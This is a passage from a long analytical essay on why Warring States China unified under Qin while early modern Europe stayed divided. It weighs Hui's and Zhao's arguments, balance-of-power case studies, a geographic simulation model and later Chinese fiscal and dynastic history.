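Zhao reads the same history as evidence against her. France under Louis XIV centralised its government, then lost repeatedly to Britain, where the Glorious Revolution of 1688 had limited the king's power. He explains this using two terms from the sociologist Michael Mann. France gained more despotic power, a ruler's ability to act without society's consent, while Britain gained more infrastructural power, the ability to reach into society and carry out policies. Once the British elite agreed on a policy in parliament, the government could often raise more money than France. Paying for war with money also gave European states a reason to promote trade and technology.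 Zhao argues that the Warring States had no such alternative, so all of them had to compete by adopting reforms like Shang Yang's.

Zhao and Hui's disagreement is partly over a label. Zhao counts any reliance on money and lenders as part of the "self-weakening" path, while Hui looks at whether the state's own capacity grew. Hui's definition is clearer, but if Britain was a self-strengthened state, then self-strengthening reforms do not always favour domination. Britain's reform may have mattered most in Europe, and Britain used it to keep the continent divided. Reform makes a state more powerful, but whether that leads towards empire depends on the state's aims and whom it pays to fight.

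### Too many differences

Zhao admires much of Hui's book, which he calls the first full comparison of the two systems, and he finds most of its detailed reasoning rigorous. His main objection is that no researcher could isolate a cause by comparing them, because the differences between ancient China and early modern Europe are, he writes, as numerous as the hairs on an ox. He prefers Max Weber's question of why capitalism arose in Europe rather than in China at the same time, because it at least holds the date constant.

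He also thinks that Hui's question is too narrow to test her answer. In his view, she is asking why the First Emperor could unify China and Napoleon could not unify Europe, and a single contrast has many plausible explanations. A theory that had to explain several outcomes would be harder to invent. But adding a second outcome can make the comparison less clean. China both united and developed a bureaucracy, whereas Europe developed bureaucracies without uniting and Rome united much of Europe without a bureaucracy like Qin's, so neither contrasts with China on both outcomes.

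Hui's book tries to explain a second outcome, how rulers treated their subjects. She argues that war forced Chinese rulers to bargain for their people's support by granting land, publishing laws and tolerating criticism, and she describes the results as early citizenship rights. Zhao objects that Qin's laws existed to control people, and that it offered rewards alongside punishments for the same purpose. Hui defines such rights minimally, as enforceable claims on the state that arise from bargaining over the means of war. Land grants might meet that definition, but it is harder to see how a subject of Qin could have enforced a right to criticise the king. The second outcome therefore gives her theory only limited extra support.

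Zhao also objects that Hui writes as if European rulers could have built strong administrations but preferred expedients. Zhao thinks that if Louis XIV had read Shang Yang and tried to follow his advice, he would certainly have failed. Shang Yang had to overcome only a nobility that was already in decline, but Louis faced powerful nobles, a powerful Church and a strong middle class. Europe's self-governing commercial towns had also grown up before its wars intensified, so states that could not compel men to serve could hire them with the towns' money. This worked well for a time, but reliance on that money gave the towns a bargaining position that no Chinese merchant had.

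Some recent scholarship supports part of this. The review essay *New Perspectives on State Formation* discusses work that sees the medieval Church as the main instigator of political balancing in Europe, both among states and between rulers and powerful groups inside them. If that is correct, the Church, which had no equivalent in China, encouraged balancing centuries before Hui's comparison begins in 1495.

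However, Zhao may underestimate the opposition in China. Pines argues that Qin in the fifth century BC had much the same aristocratic turmoil as its rivals, and nobles in Chu killed Wu Qi for his reforms. Shang Yang's success was not guaranteed, even though he faced no Church or independent towns.

Hui answers the question of choice by attributing the different starting points to whether trade expanded before or after the states began to compete as a system. She concedes a good deal here, because if she is right, mercenaries and loans were a step between Europe's commercial wealth and its lasting division, not the original cause. Her account of how these expedients locked rulers in could still be correct, but a sixteenth-century king would have had little ability to give them up.

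China's starting point was also less different from Europe's than she suggests. Zhao calls the early Chinese states' habit of granting conquered land to nobles a typical self-weakening policy, and Chen's data show that Jin and Chu relied on vassals as well as appointed officials. Rulers in both early China and early modern Europe used middlemen, but they differed in how soon they managed to get rid of them.

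### Spain, and France's position

Zhao attributes much of Napoleon's failure to nationalism. He argues that ordinary people in the Warring States cared little about who ruled them, so Qin faced no lasting guerrilla resistance. Advisers also moved freely between courts, he says, which let Qin recruit talented foreigners. He thinks these wars were partly like civil wars. But by 1808 many Spaniards felt they belonged to a nation, and they kept fighting Napoleon after their army had been beaten.

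Hui has replied to a similar argument of his that European contractors, financiers and educated men also served the highest bidder. This is a fair point about the sixteenth century, but not about Spain under Napoleon, where the resistance came largely from people nobody had hired. Her own explanation is that Napoleon let Spanish soldiers go home instead of killing them. That accounts for some of the guerrillas' fighters, but not for why so many civilians helped them.

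Zhao also argues that Qin is the wrong counterpart for France. France had Spain to the south, Britain to the west, Prussia to the north, and Austria and Russia to the east. That makes it more like Wei, which had enemies on every side, than like Qin, which could expand from the edge of the system. If he is right, Napoleon's failure is less surprising, since Wei's bid failed too. Hui rejects geography, weapons and culture as explanations of the different outcomes, while Zhao thinks she badly underrates geography, especially distance.

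Sinno finds Hui's European chapter more persuasive than Zhao does, but his complaint that she relies on factors outside her theory applies especially to that chapter. Spanish guerrilla warfare, the energy released by the French Revolution and Napoleon's intelligence are all important to her narrative, but her theory predicts none of them.

### How much two cases can settle

If each of Hui's six conditions could be either favourable or unfavourable, there would be 64 combinations. Her two cases cover only two of these, because all six conditions favoured Qin and all six were against Napoleon. These cases don't show whether Napoleon would have won if Britain had been poor, or if he had needed no allies, or only if both had been true. Adding nationalism and France's exposed position raises the number of combinations to 256, but there are still only two cases.

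Comparing one state with itself at different dates gives better evidence. France had the same climate, mountains and neighbours in 1810 as in 1780, so none of these can explain why it conquered so much more after the Revolution. The same reasoning applies to Qin before and after 356 BC. In both states, a stronger administration came with far greater success in war, which makes it likely that reform helped. The French evidence is less clear because conscription, nationalism and Napoleon all arrived within a few years, and because conquest itself may have strengthened the French state, as Castro argues.

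But these comparisons mostly concern how far a state can expand, not whether its conquests last. To explain why Qin's expansion ended in empire and Napoleon's in defeat, Hui must again compare two states that differed in almost everything, and there Zhao's objection holds. Her explanation is most convincing where it links Napoleon's reliance on allies to their desertion, because historians can trace that link step by step through the events of 1812 and 1813. Her claim that mass killing kept Qin's rivals from recovering is among the least convincing parts.

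Competition among states produced an empire in China but had not done so in Europe by 1815, after three centuries, so neither an empire nor a restored balance of power is inevitable. Finding out which outcome is more common, and whether reform, distance or something else usually decides it, requires studying more state systems.

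## Other state systems and geographical models

Theorists developed balance of power theory mainly from modern European history, so they may have mistaken a European pattern for a general one. Nine scholars, including Hui, therefore studied other parts of the world. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little et al., 2007) reports their joint results from eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains the full studies.

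### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

The studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, Warring States China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors left out the present world, since nobody knows which states will be powerful in 20 or 50 years.

Their definition of a system is looser than the one Hui took from Levy, since it requires only that each state take the others' behaviour into account. A state counts as balancing only if it is trying to check the state that might dominate the whole system. The editors call it bandwagoning when a king allies with the strongest state against a neighbour he fears more, even if he thinks of it as self-defence. They ask separately whether states tried to balance and whether the system stayed balanced.

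Systems often failed to stay balanced even where states tried to balance. The editors write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean control over other states' foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical once one state dominates most of it. The Roman case counts as hierarchical even though Rome never conquered the Parthians to its east. Qin's predominance therefore looks fairly normal, but their finding does not show how often a dominant state went on to rule all the others directly.

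The eight studies are also a poor guide to how common dominance is, because several follow a future empire through its rise. The Indian study stops in 232 BC, around the death of Ashoka, whose empire covered most of the subcontinent. Any history that starts with many states and stops near an empire's peak will record a failure of balance.

A biased sample can still refute a universal law. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", and a few long-lasting exceptions are enough to disprove this claim.

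### Assyria and Persia

Assyria expanded from what is now northern Iraq. In 853 BC a coalition of kings from Syria and its surroundings fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and slowed its advance. About a century later, King Tiglath-Pileser III strengthened the army and turned many defeated kingdoms into provinces under his own governors. By 670 BC his successors dominated the Near East and had invaded Egypt. As in Qin, administrative reform came before the largest conquests.

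Assyria never held Babylonia securely, though, and in 612 BC the Babylonians and the Medes, a people from Iran, destroyed the Assyrian capital. Several large kingdoms then divided the region. This division, which a follower of Waltz could call a restored balance, lasted only about seventy years before Persia conquered Babylon and most of the rest.

Persia had less success in Greece. In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of about thirty Greek city-states defeated a Persian invasion, although Thebes and several others had sided with Persia. Richard Little, who studied this case, found that the Aegean Sea and the strait of the Hellespont were also an important barrier to Persian expansion. Most of the mainland cities stayed independent of any empire until Macedonia defeated them in 338 BC, so a balance lasted about 140 years in Greece.

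The contrast fits administrative capacity, the explanation for the growth of empires that Kaufman and colleagues find most promising. An empire grows larger and lasts longer when its rulers learn to govern distant people and use those people's resources to gain more power. The editors also cite the collective-action problem and uncertainty about which state is the real threat. Copying a rival's reforms is also hard, because powerful people at home lose by them. These explanations are close to Hui's theory, which the editors used to organise their hypotheses.

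They find two main influences that work against domination by a single state. People with a strong local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, which makes conquests harder to keep. New powers can also enter the system from outside. In Europe, Russia and later the United States helped to stop states that threatened to dominate the continent. No outside power played this role in the late Warring States period. Qin itself took the land in Sichuan, on its south-western edge, in 316 BC and used it as a supply base against Chu.

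### Narrowing the theory

The ancient cases are a problem for balance-of-power theory even if its defenders narrow its scope. One existing version covers only states that share land borders and have no "offshore balancer", a distant power that intervenes from across the sea. This restriction may help to explain why states have not formed a great alliance against the United States, which has oceans on both sides. But the editors note that most of the systems they studied were connected by land most of the time. Qin and Assyria were land powers surrounded by other land powers, and this version of the theory should work best in those conditions.

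Another defence is that we should expect only some states to balance. Neighbours of the rising state have the most to fear, and strong states have the best chance of stopping it. The eight coalitions against Qin allow a rough test. Wei, on Qin's border, joined all eight. Han joined six, Zhao five, Chu and Yan four each, and distant Qi only three. Distance predicts membership quite well, except that Chu joined less often than its long border with Qin would suggest.

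Strength does not explain which states joined the coalitions against Qin. Qi was Qin's most powerful rival for much of the period before 284 BC, but it joined only two of the four coalitions that began in those years, while the weaker Han and Wei joined all four. The theory can therefore help explain which states balance, but not why their efforts failed.

Some historians of international relations have argued that a balance of power depends on people having the idea of one, and that the ancient world lacked it. If they are right, ancient empires are not evidence against a theory about modern states. China fits this view poorly, because advocates of *hezong* explicitly proposed uniting the weaker states against the strongest. They may have valued this only as an emergency measure, whereas many European statesmen came to see the balance as good in itself. But if a balance requires that attitude,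 then the attitude, rather than anarchy, explains much of Europe's record.

The most defensible version of balance-of-power theory predicts only that a state threatening to dominate will usually provoke some resistance. Chinese history supports this. But the claim is much weaker than Waltz's, and it gives no reason to expect that several states will survive.

### A simulated map

Geography might explain where resistance succeeds. In the best-known argument of this kind, Jared Diamond wrote in the 1990s that mountains, forests and an indented coastline had broken Europe into separate states, while China's heartland was open and easier to unite. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China proper, the traditional farming area south of the Great Wall, lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent of Europe. The Scholar's Stage's *Geography and Chinese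 History* adds that such explanations tend to focus on China's unified empires and leave out its long periods of division.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) turned Diamond's idea into a computer model. It divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about as far as a healthy adult can walk in a day. China has 1,415 of these cells and western Europe 1,285. Each cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in 500 five-year periods to AD 1500.

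In every period, a cell may have a conflict with one of its neighbours. The chance is proportional to how much food its land can produce, because rich land is more tempting to attack. A cell half as productive as the best one has a conflict in half of the periods, on average. If the two cells already belong to the same state, nothing changes. If they belong to different states, there is a war, which the first state wins with probability

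*Y*₁ / [(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂)(1 + *g*)]

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the total productivity of the land each state holds. The term *g* measures how much ruggedness, heat or cold hinders an attack, using the more difficult of the two cells. The winner annexes only the cell in dispute.

Suppose one state has a total productivity of 30 and the other 10. On easy ground, where *g* is zero, the larger state wins 75 percent of the time and the smaller one 25 percent. For a cell more rugged than 90 percent of the others, *g* is at least 2. At exactly 2, the larger state wins 25 percent of the time, the smaller one wins about 8 percent, and two-thirds of wars end without conquest. The researchers based this value on estimates from military history that difficult terrain roughly doubles a defender's effectiveness.

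Wars across the sea are possible only up to about 330 kilometres and are a tenth as likely as wars on land. A state can use only a third of its overseas resources in such a war. Border cells can also break away, and each is more likely to do so if the state has a long frontier. Doubling the number of border cells therefore roughly quadruples the expected losses, because twice as many cells could leave and each is twice as likely to do so. The researchers estimate that a state covering all of western Europe would have to conquer about 90 cells every 250 years just to replace those it lost, compared with 22 for a state covering China.

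### How often China and Europe unite

To measure unity, the researchers squared each state's share of a region's cells and added up the results. A single state holding every cell scores 1, while five equal states score 0.2. On average over 30 runs of the model, China's score passed 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around AD 500, and came close to 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2 in AD 1500. Europe typically ended with several medium-sized states surrounded by small ones.

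They then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered.

| Obstacles of terrain, climate and sea | Differences in land productivity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Included | Removed | Almost the same |
| Removed | Included | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Removed | Removed | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

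Either kind of geography is therefore enough to make China unite sooner. The location of mountains matters more than their number. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, away from the large, fertile plain in the north, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate some of Europe's best regions. A state that holds the whole northern plain has far more resources than any state elsewhere in China.

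The model also suggests that both China and Europe are unusual, though in opposite directions. Complete unification happens only in the simulated China, while Europe stays divided, though less so than South-east Asia. Large, dominant states regularly appear in the Middle East and northern India, and a single dominant state with some independent neighbours is a common intermediate result.

### What the model leaves out

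The model's timing is a problem, because the simulated China reaches a score of 0.5 some 700 years after Qin completed its conquests in 221 BC. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that much of southern China remained outside Chinese control under Qin and for centuries afterwards, so real unification was also gradual. This is reasonable but only partly answers the objection, because the Warring States lay mainly in the north and centre. In the illustrated run, most cells are still independent in 750 BC, and one state holds the whole north by AD 500. The model's starting point may partly explain the delay, since the Zhou kings already ruled or controlled much of the Yellow River region in 1000 BC.

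The model also predicts the winner poorly. In the basic version, every Chinese empire begins on one of three neighbouring plains, in the north-centre, the middle Yangzi or the lower Yangzi. Qin's home, the Wei valley in the north-west, becomes a starting point only when the model includes the effects of the steppe and of loess, a soft soil that early farmers could work easily.

The model has no alliances because strategic decisions would have made it too complicated to run. The researchers expect that adding them would strengthen their results. In their view, Europe had several centres of similar size that could combine against a threat, while in China the early growth of one large northern state made resistance futile, so weaker states joined it. They doubt that such balancing was ever a stable option in China.

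This fits some later periods better than the Warring States. Before 284 BC, Wei, Zhao, Qi and other states divided the northern plain, and balancing had by then helped to keep states independent for more than three centuries. Alliances beat Qin as late as 247 BC. The paper mentions Qin's reforms only in a footnote, which notes that other states reformed too. Hui would agree, but she thinks Qin reformed more thoroughly.

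Tests on other continents give another reason for caution. The basic model produces large states across sub-Saharan Africa, where the researchers count no large and lasting farming state outside Ethiopia before 1500. It also produces empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, although the most advanced states in the Americas were in Mesoamerica and the Andes. The researchers corrected these errors by adding tropical disease, a later start for African states, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. Each addition is plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the errors, so the improved maps are not independent evidence for the model.

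The basic simulations do not produce a Roman Empire. Neither making the land around the Mediterranean more fertile nor giving Rome a military advantage produces one on its own. Making both changes produces larger Mediterranean empires, though they seldom reach beyond the Alps. So even in a model designed to test geography, a state's own strength can matter a great deal when the setting is favourable.

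### The threat from the steppe

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, look at external threats rather than internal barriers. Before 1800, China's main external threat came from one direction, the northern grasslands, where mounted nomads could retreat out of reach after attacking. Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, including Vikings, Arabs and Magyars.

In their model, an army's strength falls with distance from the capital, and the cost of an army rises with the square of its strength. In an invented example, a region collects 120 in taxes, and stopping a severe threat on one frontier takes an army of strength 10, which costs 100. A single empire can afford this army, but if two equal states share the region, each has only 60, so the state on that frontier can't afford it.

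Now suppose there are two weaker threats at opposite ends, and an army of strength 5 can stop each one. Two states with capitals near their own frontiers would pay 25 each. If an empire has its capital in the middle and distance reduces its army's strength by 6 units, it needs an army of 11, which costs 121, more than its whole income. Several smaller threats can therefore favour division, while one severe threat favours a large state.

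Ko and colleagues tested this on China by comparing the number of nomadic attacks in each decade with whether the country was united. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade. Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of unity in the same decade, but a 2 point higher chance in the next. Because unity tends to persist, the estimated long-run increase was larger, between 6.3 and 8.3 points. The estimates changed little when the researchers accounted for droughts, floods and periods of nomadic rule, but they cannot fully rule out that something else drove both attacks and unity.

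This evidence begins in 220 BC, a year after Qin finished its conquests, so it cannot explain the first unification. The model also takes the number of states as given and covers only whether they can pay for their defence. Qin, Zhao and Yan all bordered the steppe and built walls against it. The model implies that this burden should have weakened them against rivals further south, yet Qin won. Fighting nomads may have improved their armies, as it did when Zhao adopted cavalry, but that is a different mechanism, and it would have helped Zhao and Yan as well.

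### Hui's objections to geography, weapons and culture

Hui does not think China's landscape made it easier to unite. Mountains and rivers divided the Chinese states too. The Qinling range separated Qin from Chu, and armies from the east had to go through narrow passes to reach Qin. The same barriers existed when Wei was taking land from Qin and when Qin was taking land from Wei, so they cannot explain the reversal.

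That is a good argument about timing, but it does not show that geography was unimportant. A constant condition can make one outcome more likely for centuries without determining when it happens. In the simulations, a barrier on the edge of the richest region also has a different effect from one running through the middle of it, so counting China's mountains is not enough. However, Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their cases. City-states flourished on the flat land of Mesopotamia as well as in mountainous Greece. The sea helped to stop Persia, but Rome later used it as a transport route.

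Hui argues that if better offensive weapons made conquest easier, Europe should have united rather than China. European armies had guns that could break down medieval walls, while the Chinese states fought without gunpowder. This argument is convincing for the first decades after 1494, but European engineers soon developed low, thick fortifications that could withstand cannon, and sieges again became slow and expensive. Even so, weapons do not seem to explain why China united and Europe did not, because ancient Chinese cities also had massive walls and Qin conquered them anyway.

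She also considers the cultural unity of the Warring States overstated. They wrote their characters differently, so the First Emperor had to standardise the script after his conquests. Some of the unity cited as a cause of the empire was therefore a result of it. European elites, meanwhile, shared a Church and Latin, and their ruling families intermarried. The strongest remaining cultural explanation is political memory. Chinese rulers remembered a single king with authority over all of them, and a state that promised to restore unity may have seemed more legitimate than Napoleon did. But no one in the six states seems to have surrendered early for that reason.

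### How geography and reform work together

The war formula in Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model suggests a way to combine the two explanations. The chance that a war ends in conquest by either side is 1/(1 + *g*), which depends only on terrain and climate. The states' relative strength determines which side is more likely to conquer the other.

Suppose two states have equally productive land, but one has reformed and mobilises 12 percent of its people while the other mobilises 5 percent, as in the earlier example. The reformed state then gets 2.4 times as many soldiers from its land. If the formula uses soldiers instead of productivity, the reformed state wins 71 percent of wars on easy ground and the other wins 29 percent. Where *g* is 2, these figures fall to about 24 and 10 percent. The reformed state still wins more than twice as often, but it grows much more slowly, which gives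 its rivals time to copy it or form an alliance.

A favourable landscape therefore raises the chance that some state will succeed, and reforms help to determine which one. Over many bids, even a modest difference in the odds can decide whether the system survives. In the earlier illustration, where each bid had a one-in-ten chance of success, a system had only a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty bids. If barriers reduce the odds to one in fifty, its chance of surviving rises to 67 percent.

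Geography and reform probably complement each other as explanations of why Qin could conquer its whole system. Good roads, supply depots and obedient officials let Qin cross terrain that had stopped earlier armies, and the large farming regions it captured made those officials worth having.

The simulations imply that without Qin, some other state would probably have united northern China eventually, even if its government had been no better than its rivals'. Hui thinks the outcome depended much more on strategy, and that China could have stayed divided. The Warring States period happened only once, so it cannot show which view is right. The geographical view would gain support if the same land kept reuniting under very different governments.

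## What happened to competition after unification

By 221 BC Qin had no rivals left, but its empire lasted only fifteen years. One restraint in Hui's theory, the rising costs of expansion, still applied after Qin had defeated its rivals.

### Why Qin fell so quickly

After conquering the other Warring States, the First Emperor sent armies north to the Ordos, the dry country inside the great bend of the Yellow River, and south to what are now Guangdong and Guangxi. Hui writes that Qin drafted more than 800,000 men for these frontiers, while about 1.4 million convicts worked on the emperor's palaces and tomb. The emperor died in 210 BC. His successor increased the burdens and punishments but took little interest in administration. Revolts broke out in 209, and the dynasty fell in 206.

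Unlike Qin's earlier conquests, the new frontiers could provide few resources for further expansion. Few people lived on the northern grasslands, and the Yue peoples in the south spoke languages that northerners could not understand. Qin also had to supply armies at opposite ends of the empire at once.

The figures for drafted men and convicts are probably too high. If the empire had about 20 million people and a quarter of them were men of working age, a total of 2.2 million would be 44 percent of those men. The totals may count some men twice or add up several years. Han writers, whose dynasty had replaced Qin, also had a reason to exaggerate Qin's cruelty.

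Expansion alone cannot explain Qin's collapse either. The Han emperor Wu, who ruled from 140 to 87 BC, conquered more distant lands than Qin had and turned a budget surplus into a deficit, but his dynasty survived. It raised new revenue from state monopolies on salt and iron and later reduced its ambitions. The Sui dynasty, which reunited China in AD 589, responded to similar deficits by taking more from its people, and it fell in 618. Qin's bad succession therefore probably mattered too. The lack of rivals may also have mattered, because defeats by other states had forced Qin to pause in 257 and 247 BC, and after 221 no neighbour was strong enough to force another pause.

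### How the Han rebuilt the empire

When a dynasty ends, one family loses the throne, but a multistate system returns only if several governments then keep their own armies and taxes. This nearly happened after Qin fell. In a 2008 essay for The American Interest, Hui recounts that the rebel leader Xiang Yu tried to revive the old states, but another rebel, Liu Bang, defeated him and founded the Han dynasty in 202 BC.

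Liu Bang could use much of what Qin had built. His Han dynasty kept Qin's counties, household registers and ranks of merit, and based its criminal law on Qin's harsh code. These institutions worked the same way across the old borders, so they were useful to anyone who wanted to govern the whole area. The old states had lost much of what they needed to recover, because Qin had killed many members of their royal families and moved many of their nobles and rich merchants to its capital.

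Even so, the restoration was slow. The early Han emperors held only the territory of the former Warring States. Pines notes that a new hereditary aristocracy grew from their relatives and early supporters. Hui dates Han control of all the territory Qin had held to 108 BC, almost a century after the dynasty's founding.

### What rulers offered people who could leave

Hui argues that unification also changed how rulers treated their subjects. She has made versions of this argument since her article *The Emergence and Demise of Nascent Constitutional Rights* (2001). In her account, Warring States rulers made concessions over land, law and debate both to win support for their wars and because a dissatisfied family or scholar could move to another state. The *Book of Odes*, a collection of early poems, contains the warning "I shall leave you and journey to that fortunate land."

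The possibility that families would leave could limit how much a ruler took. Suppose a neighbouring state takes 20 percent of each harvest, and a family would lose half a harvest by moving there. If the family expects to farm for ten more years, its current ruler can take up to 25 percent before it gains by leaving. Once one state rules both places, the family has nowhere better to go, and the ruler can take more until people starve or revolt.

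Hui's evidence is that all three concessions disappeared under the Qin dynasty. Taxes rose, punishments became harsher, and the court seized and burned most books and persecuted 460 scholars. The Han brought back only the concern for peasants' welfare, with officials tracking harvests and grain prices to send famine relief. In later periods of division, Hui says, rulers again had to limit their demands and attract talented people, although they did not restore the other two concessions. She also points to the Song dynasty (960–1279), which never controlled the whole heartland. Surrounded by hostile neighbours, it needed revenue, so it promoted trade that it could tax.

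The chapter in the *Book of Lord Shang* on attracting immigrants supports Hui's claim that states competed for people. But Qin, which won the competition, was among the harshest states, and its collective punishments made leaving dangerous. Famine relief continued for centuries after there were no rival states. The historian Bin Wong, whom Hui cites, explains that officials considered a viable peasantry necessary for successful government. Rulers therefore had a reason to help peasants even when the peasants could not leave.

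Scholars also dispute whether to call these concessions "citizenship" or "rights" at all. Wong has called citizenship "a culturally foreign concept" in China, and the political scientist Elizabeth Perry thinks Chinese ideas of rights have concerned people's livelihoods, not political power. Wong (2020), in *Citizenship in Chinese and Global History Before and After the 1890s*, similarly questions the historian Maarten Prak's use of "citizenship" for early modern China. Hui replies that such critics overlook the Warring States. In the *Mencius*, a Confucian text of that period, the "mandate of Heaven", the authority to decide who should rule, belonged to the people, and the emperor claimed it for himself only under the Han.

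But the *Mencius* gave subjects no means of enforcing such claims, so "concessions" seems the better word. If Hui is right about why rulers made these concessions, the same reason explains why the First Emperor could withdraw them so easily.

### A weaker state with safer rulers

Hui also expects unification to weaken the state, because its rulers no longer need to keep up with competitors and must govern places far from the capital. In *China's State Development in Comparative Historical Perspective* (2019), the political scientist Yuhua Wang provides figures that partly support her. He coded major fiscal policies from AD 0 to 1900 as strengthening the state if they raised tax revenue, weakening it if they lowered revenue, and neutral if they did neither. He also estimated taxes per person, measured in rice. Both series peaked in the eleventh century and then declined, with some temporary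 recoveries. In 1086 China's government collected more than ten times the share of the economy that England's did. By the early nineteenth century, England collected 15 to 20 percent and China about 1 percent.

Wang finds that Chinese rulers stayed in power longer over the same centuries. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned website that reworks his data, estimates that elites deposed about 55 percent of Chinese rulers around the year 1000 and 20 percent around 1800. In Europe, the share fell only from 46 to 30 percent. However, the site's table lists no depositions under the Northern Song (960–1127), which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 55 percent around 1000.

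*A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin 2026) covers 1,948 rulers of 448 states between 1046 BC and AD 1911. It finds that 35.7 percent died by violence or forced suicide, a risk of about 2.9 percent a year, or 45 percent over twenty years. The risk rose with the number of competing states, which fits the idea that unity made rulers safer. But an online chart by Chen and Lin shows no long-run increase in the length of emperors' reigns, and killings of rulers declined in Europe too. The evidence that later emperors faced fewer depositions is therefore better than the evidence that they ruled for longer.

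Wang attributes both trends to changes in the elite. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), a few great families married across the country and had relatives in many regions. A rebellion between 874 and 884 killed most of them. The Song then recruited officials mainly through examinations, which favoured locally connected families. These families married their neighbours.

In an invented example, private guards cost a family 10 per district, while taxes for a national army cost it 30. A family with relatives in six districts would prefer the tax to paying 60 for guards, while a family with relatives in only one would resist the tax because its guards cost 10. Scattered local families also found it harder to unite against the emperor. An elite united enough to strengthen the state can also overthrow its ruler, a trade-off that Wang (2022) calls the "sovereign's dilemma" in *The Rise and Fall of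 Imperial China*. According to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, elites deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors.

The Song show why rivals do not always make a state stronger. Defence took more than 80 percent of the government's income in 1065, and four years later the emperor and his minister Wang Anshi began to tax land that rich families had hidden and to build a national army. Powerful officials fought these reforms and had them abolished by 1085. In 1127 the Jurchens, a people from the north-east, conquered northern China. In Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, Yuhua Wang describes how he used tomb inscriptions to map the families of 137 leading politicians. In one pair he compares, a critic of the reforms had relatives mostly in nearby provinces, while a reformer's relatives lived all over the country.

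China's tax capacity peaked during a period of division, which supports Hui's argument. But it then fell while the Song still faced dangerous enemies, so external competition was not enough to sustain it. Wang's figures also begin two centuries after Qin fell, so they cannot be used to compare the strength of the Song and Qin states.

### Zhao's Confucian-Legalist state

In *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2015), Zhao focuses more on why the imperial system lasted. He argues that it combined two traditions. Confucians taught that rulers should govern by moral example, while thinkers labelled Legalists, such as Shang Yang, relied on rewards, punishments and obedient officials. Under the Han, he writes, the state "merged political and ideological power, harnessed military power and marginalized economic power". Confucian scholars gave the emperor legitimacy and staffed his government, and merchants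 never became strong enough to challenge the emperor or his officials. Zhao thinks this arrangement was adaptable enough to survive rebellions and foreign conquests until the revolution of 1911.

Hui rejected the idea of a Confucian state seven years before Zhao's book appeared. She prefers the historian Hsiao Kung-chuan's phrase "Legalism with a Confucian façade". She cites the harsh laws, and also notes that the first Ming emperor, in the fourteenth century, removed a *Mencius* passage that ranked the people above the sovereign. She also argues that Confucian ideas did little to restrain China's wars.

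Pines disagrees with Zhao for almost the opposite reason. He thinks the state became too Confucian to keep Qin's level of control, because it gave educated local elites more independence. Han population registers from tombs at Songbocun and Yinwan illustrate this. They look as thorough as Qin's, but one gives implausible numbers of men and women and the other gives implausible ages. Officials had apparently falsified them to reduce their districts' taxes, possibly with help from local families.

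This is a problem for Hui's idea of a façade as well as for Zhao's theory, since it suggests that Confucian beliefs about who deserved authority affected how much tax the state could collect. Loyalty to the emperor could also restrain powerful men. In *States and Wars*, Chen and Ma (2023) give the example of Zeng Guofan, an official who raised a private army to save the Qing dynasty from the Taiping rebels. His army could rival any force the court had, but he disbanded it within months of taking the rebel capital in 1864.

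Zhao told Sixth Tone that the Confucian half of the system relied on the examinations and on lineages (large, organised groups of relatives). Wang blames much the same institutions for the state's weakness. Both could be correct, because local elites had little reason to overthrow a government that taxed them so lightly.

### How long China stayed united

Hui objects to treating unity as China's natural condition. She counts a year as unified only if the court controlled roughly the land that Qin held in 214 BC and no warlord or organised rebellion kept an army there. Her later chapter gives these totals:

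| Dates | Dynasties and periods | Years of unity |
|---|---|---|
| 221–206 BC | Qin | 5 |
| 202 BC–AD 220 | Han, with a break in AD 9–24 | 264 |
| 220–589 | Three Kingdoms, Jin, Northern and Southern dynasties | 21 |
| 589–907 | Sui and Tang | 152 |
| 907–1279 | Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms, then Song and its northern rivals | 0 |
| 1279–1368 | Yuan (Mongol) | 73 |
| 1368–1644 | Ming | 258 |
| 1644–1911 | Qing (Manchu) | 167 |

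The total is 940 years, or 44 percent of the period. This standard is strict, because an empire fighting rebels has lost its monopoly of force but has not necessarily broken up into several states. By ordinary dynastic dates, rival states divided the heartland in 220–280, 317–589 and 907–1279, about a third of the time. So Hui is right that division was common, but her count makes the return of a multistate system look more frequent than it was.

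Her figures also show that China was united for 29 percent of the years before 1279 and 79 percent of those from then until 1911. Chen and Ma likewise do not think unity was inevitable before the tenth century. They find that wars with nomads were followed in the long run by fewer and larger farming states. They also stress the belief that all civilised people should have one ruler. In the official histories' chapters on emperors, the character for "unity" became more common between about 900 and 1300, when several states were competing for supremacy. But later dynasties usually compiled these histories, so the increase may partly reflect their wish to justify unification.

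The repeated reunifications give some support to geographical explanations, because Chinese, Mongol and Manchu rulers all ended up governing the same heartland. But the reunifications are not independent tests, because later conquerors had a model of government to copy, which Qin did not, and they ruled people who already expected a single emperor.

### Competition beyond the heartland

Unification ended competition only among the states that Qin had conquered. Chen and Ma list 2,471 battles between 221 BC and 1911. Of these, 990 were between regimes based south of the Great Wall and nomadic regimes to the north, 789 were between southern regimes, and 692 were rebellions. Since the list comes mostly from the southern regimes' records, it probably misses some fighting on the steppe.

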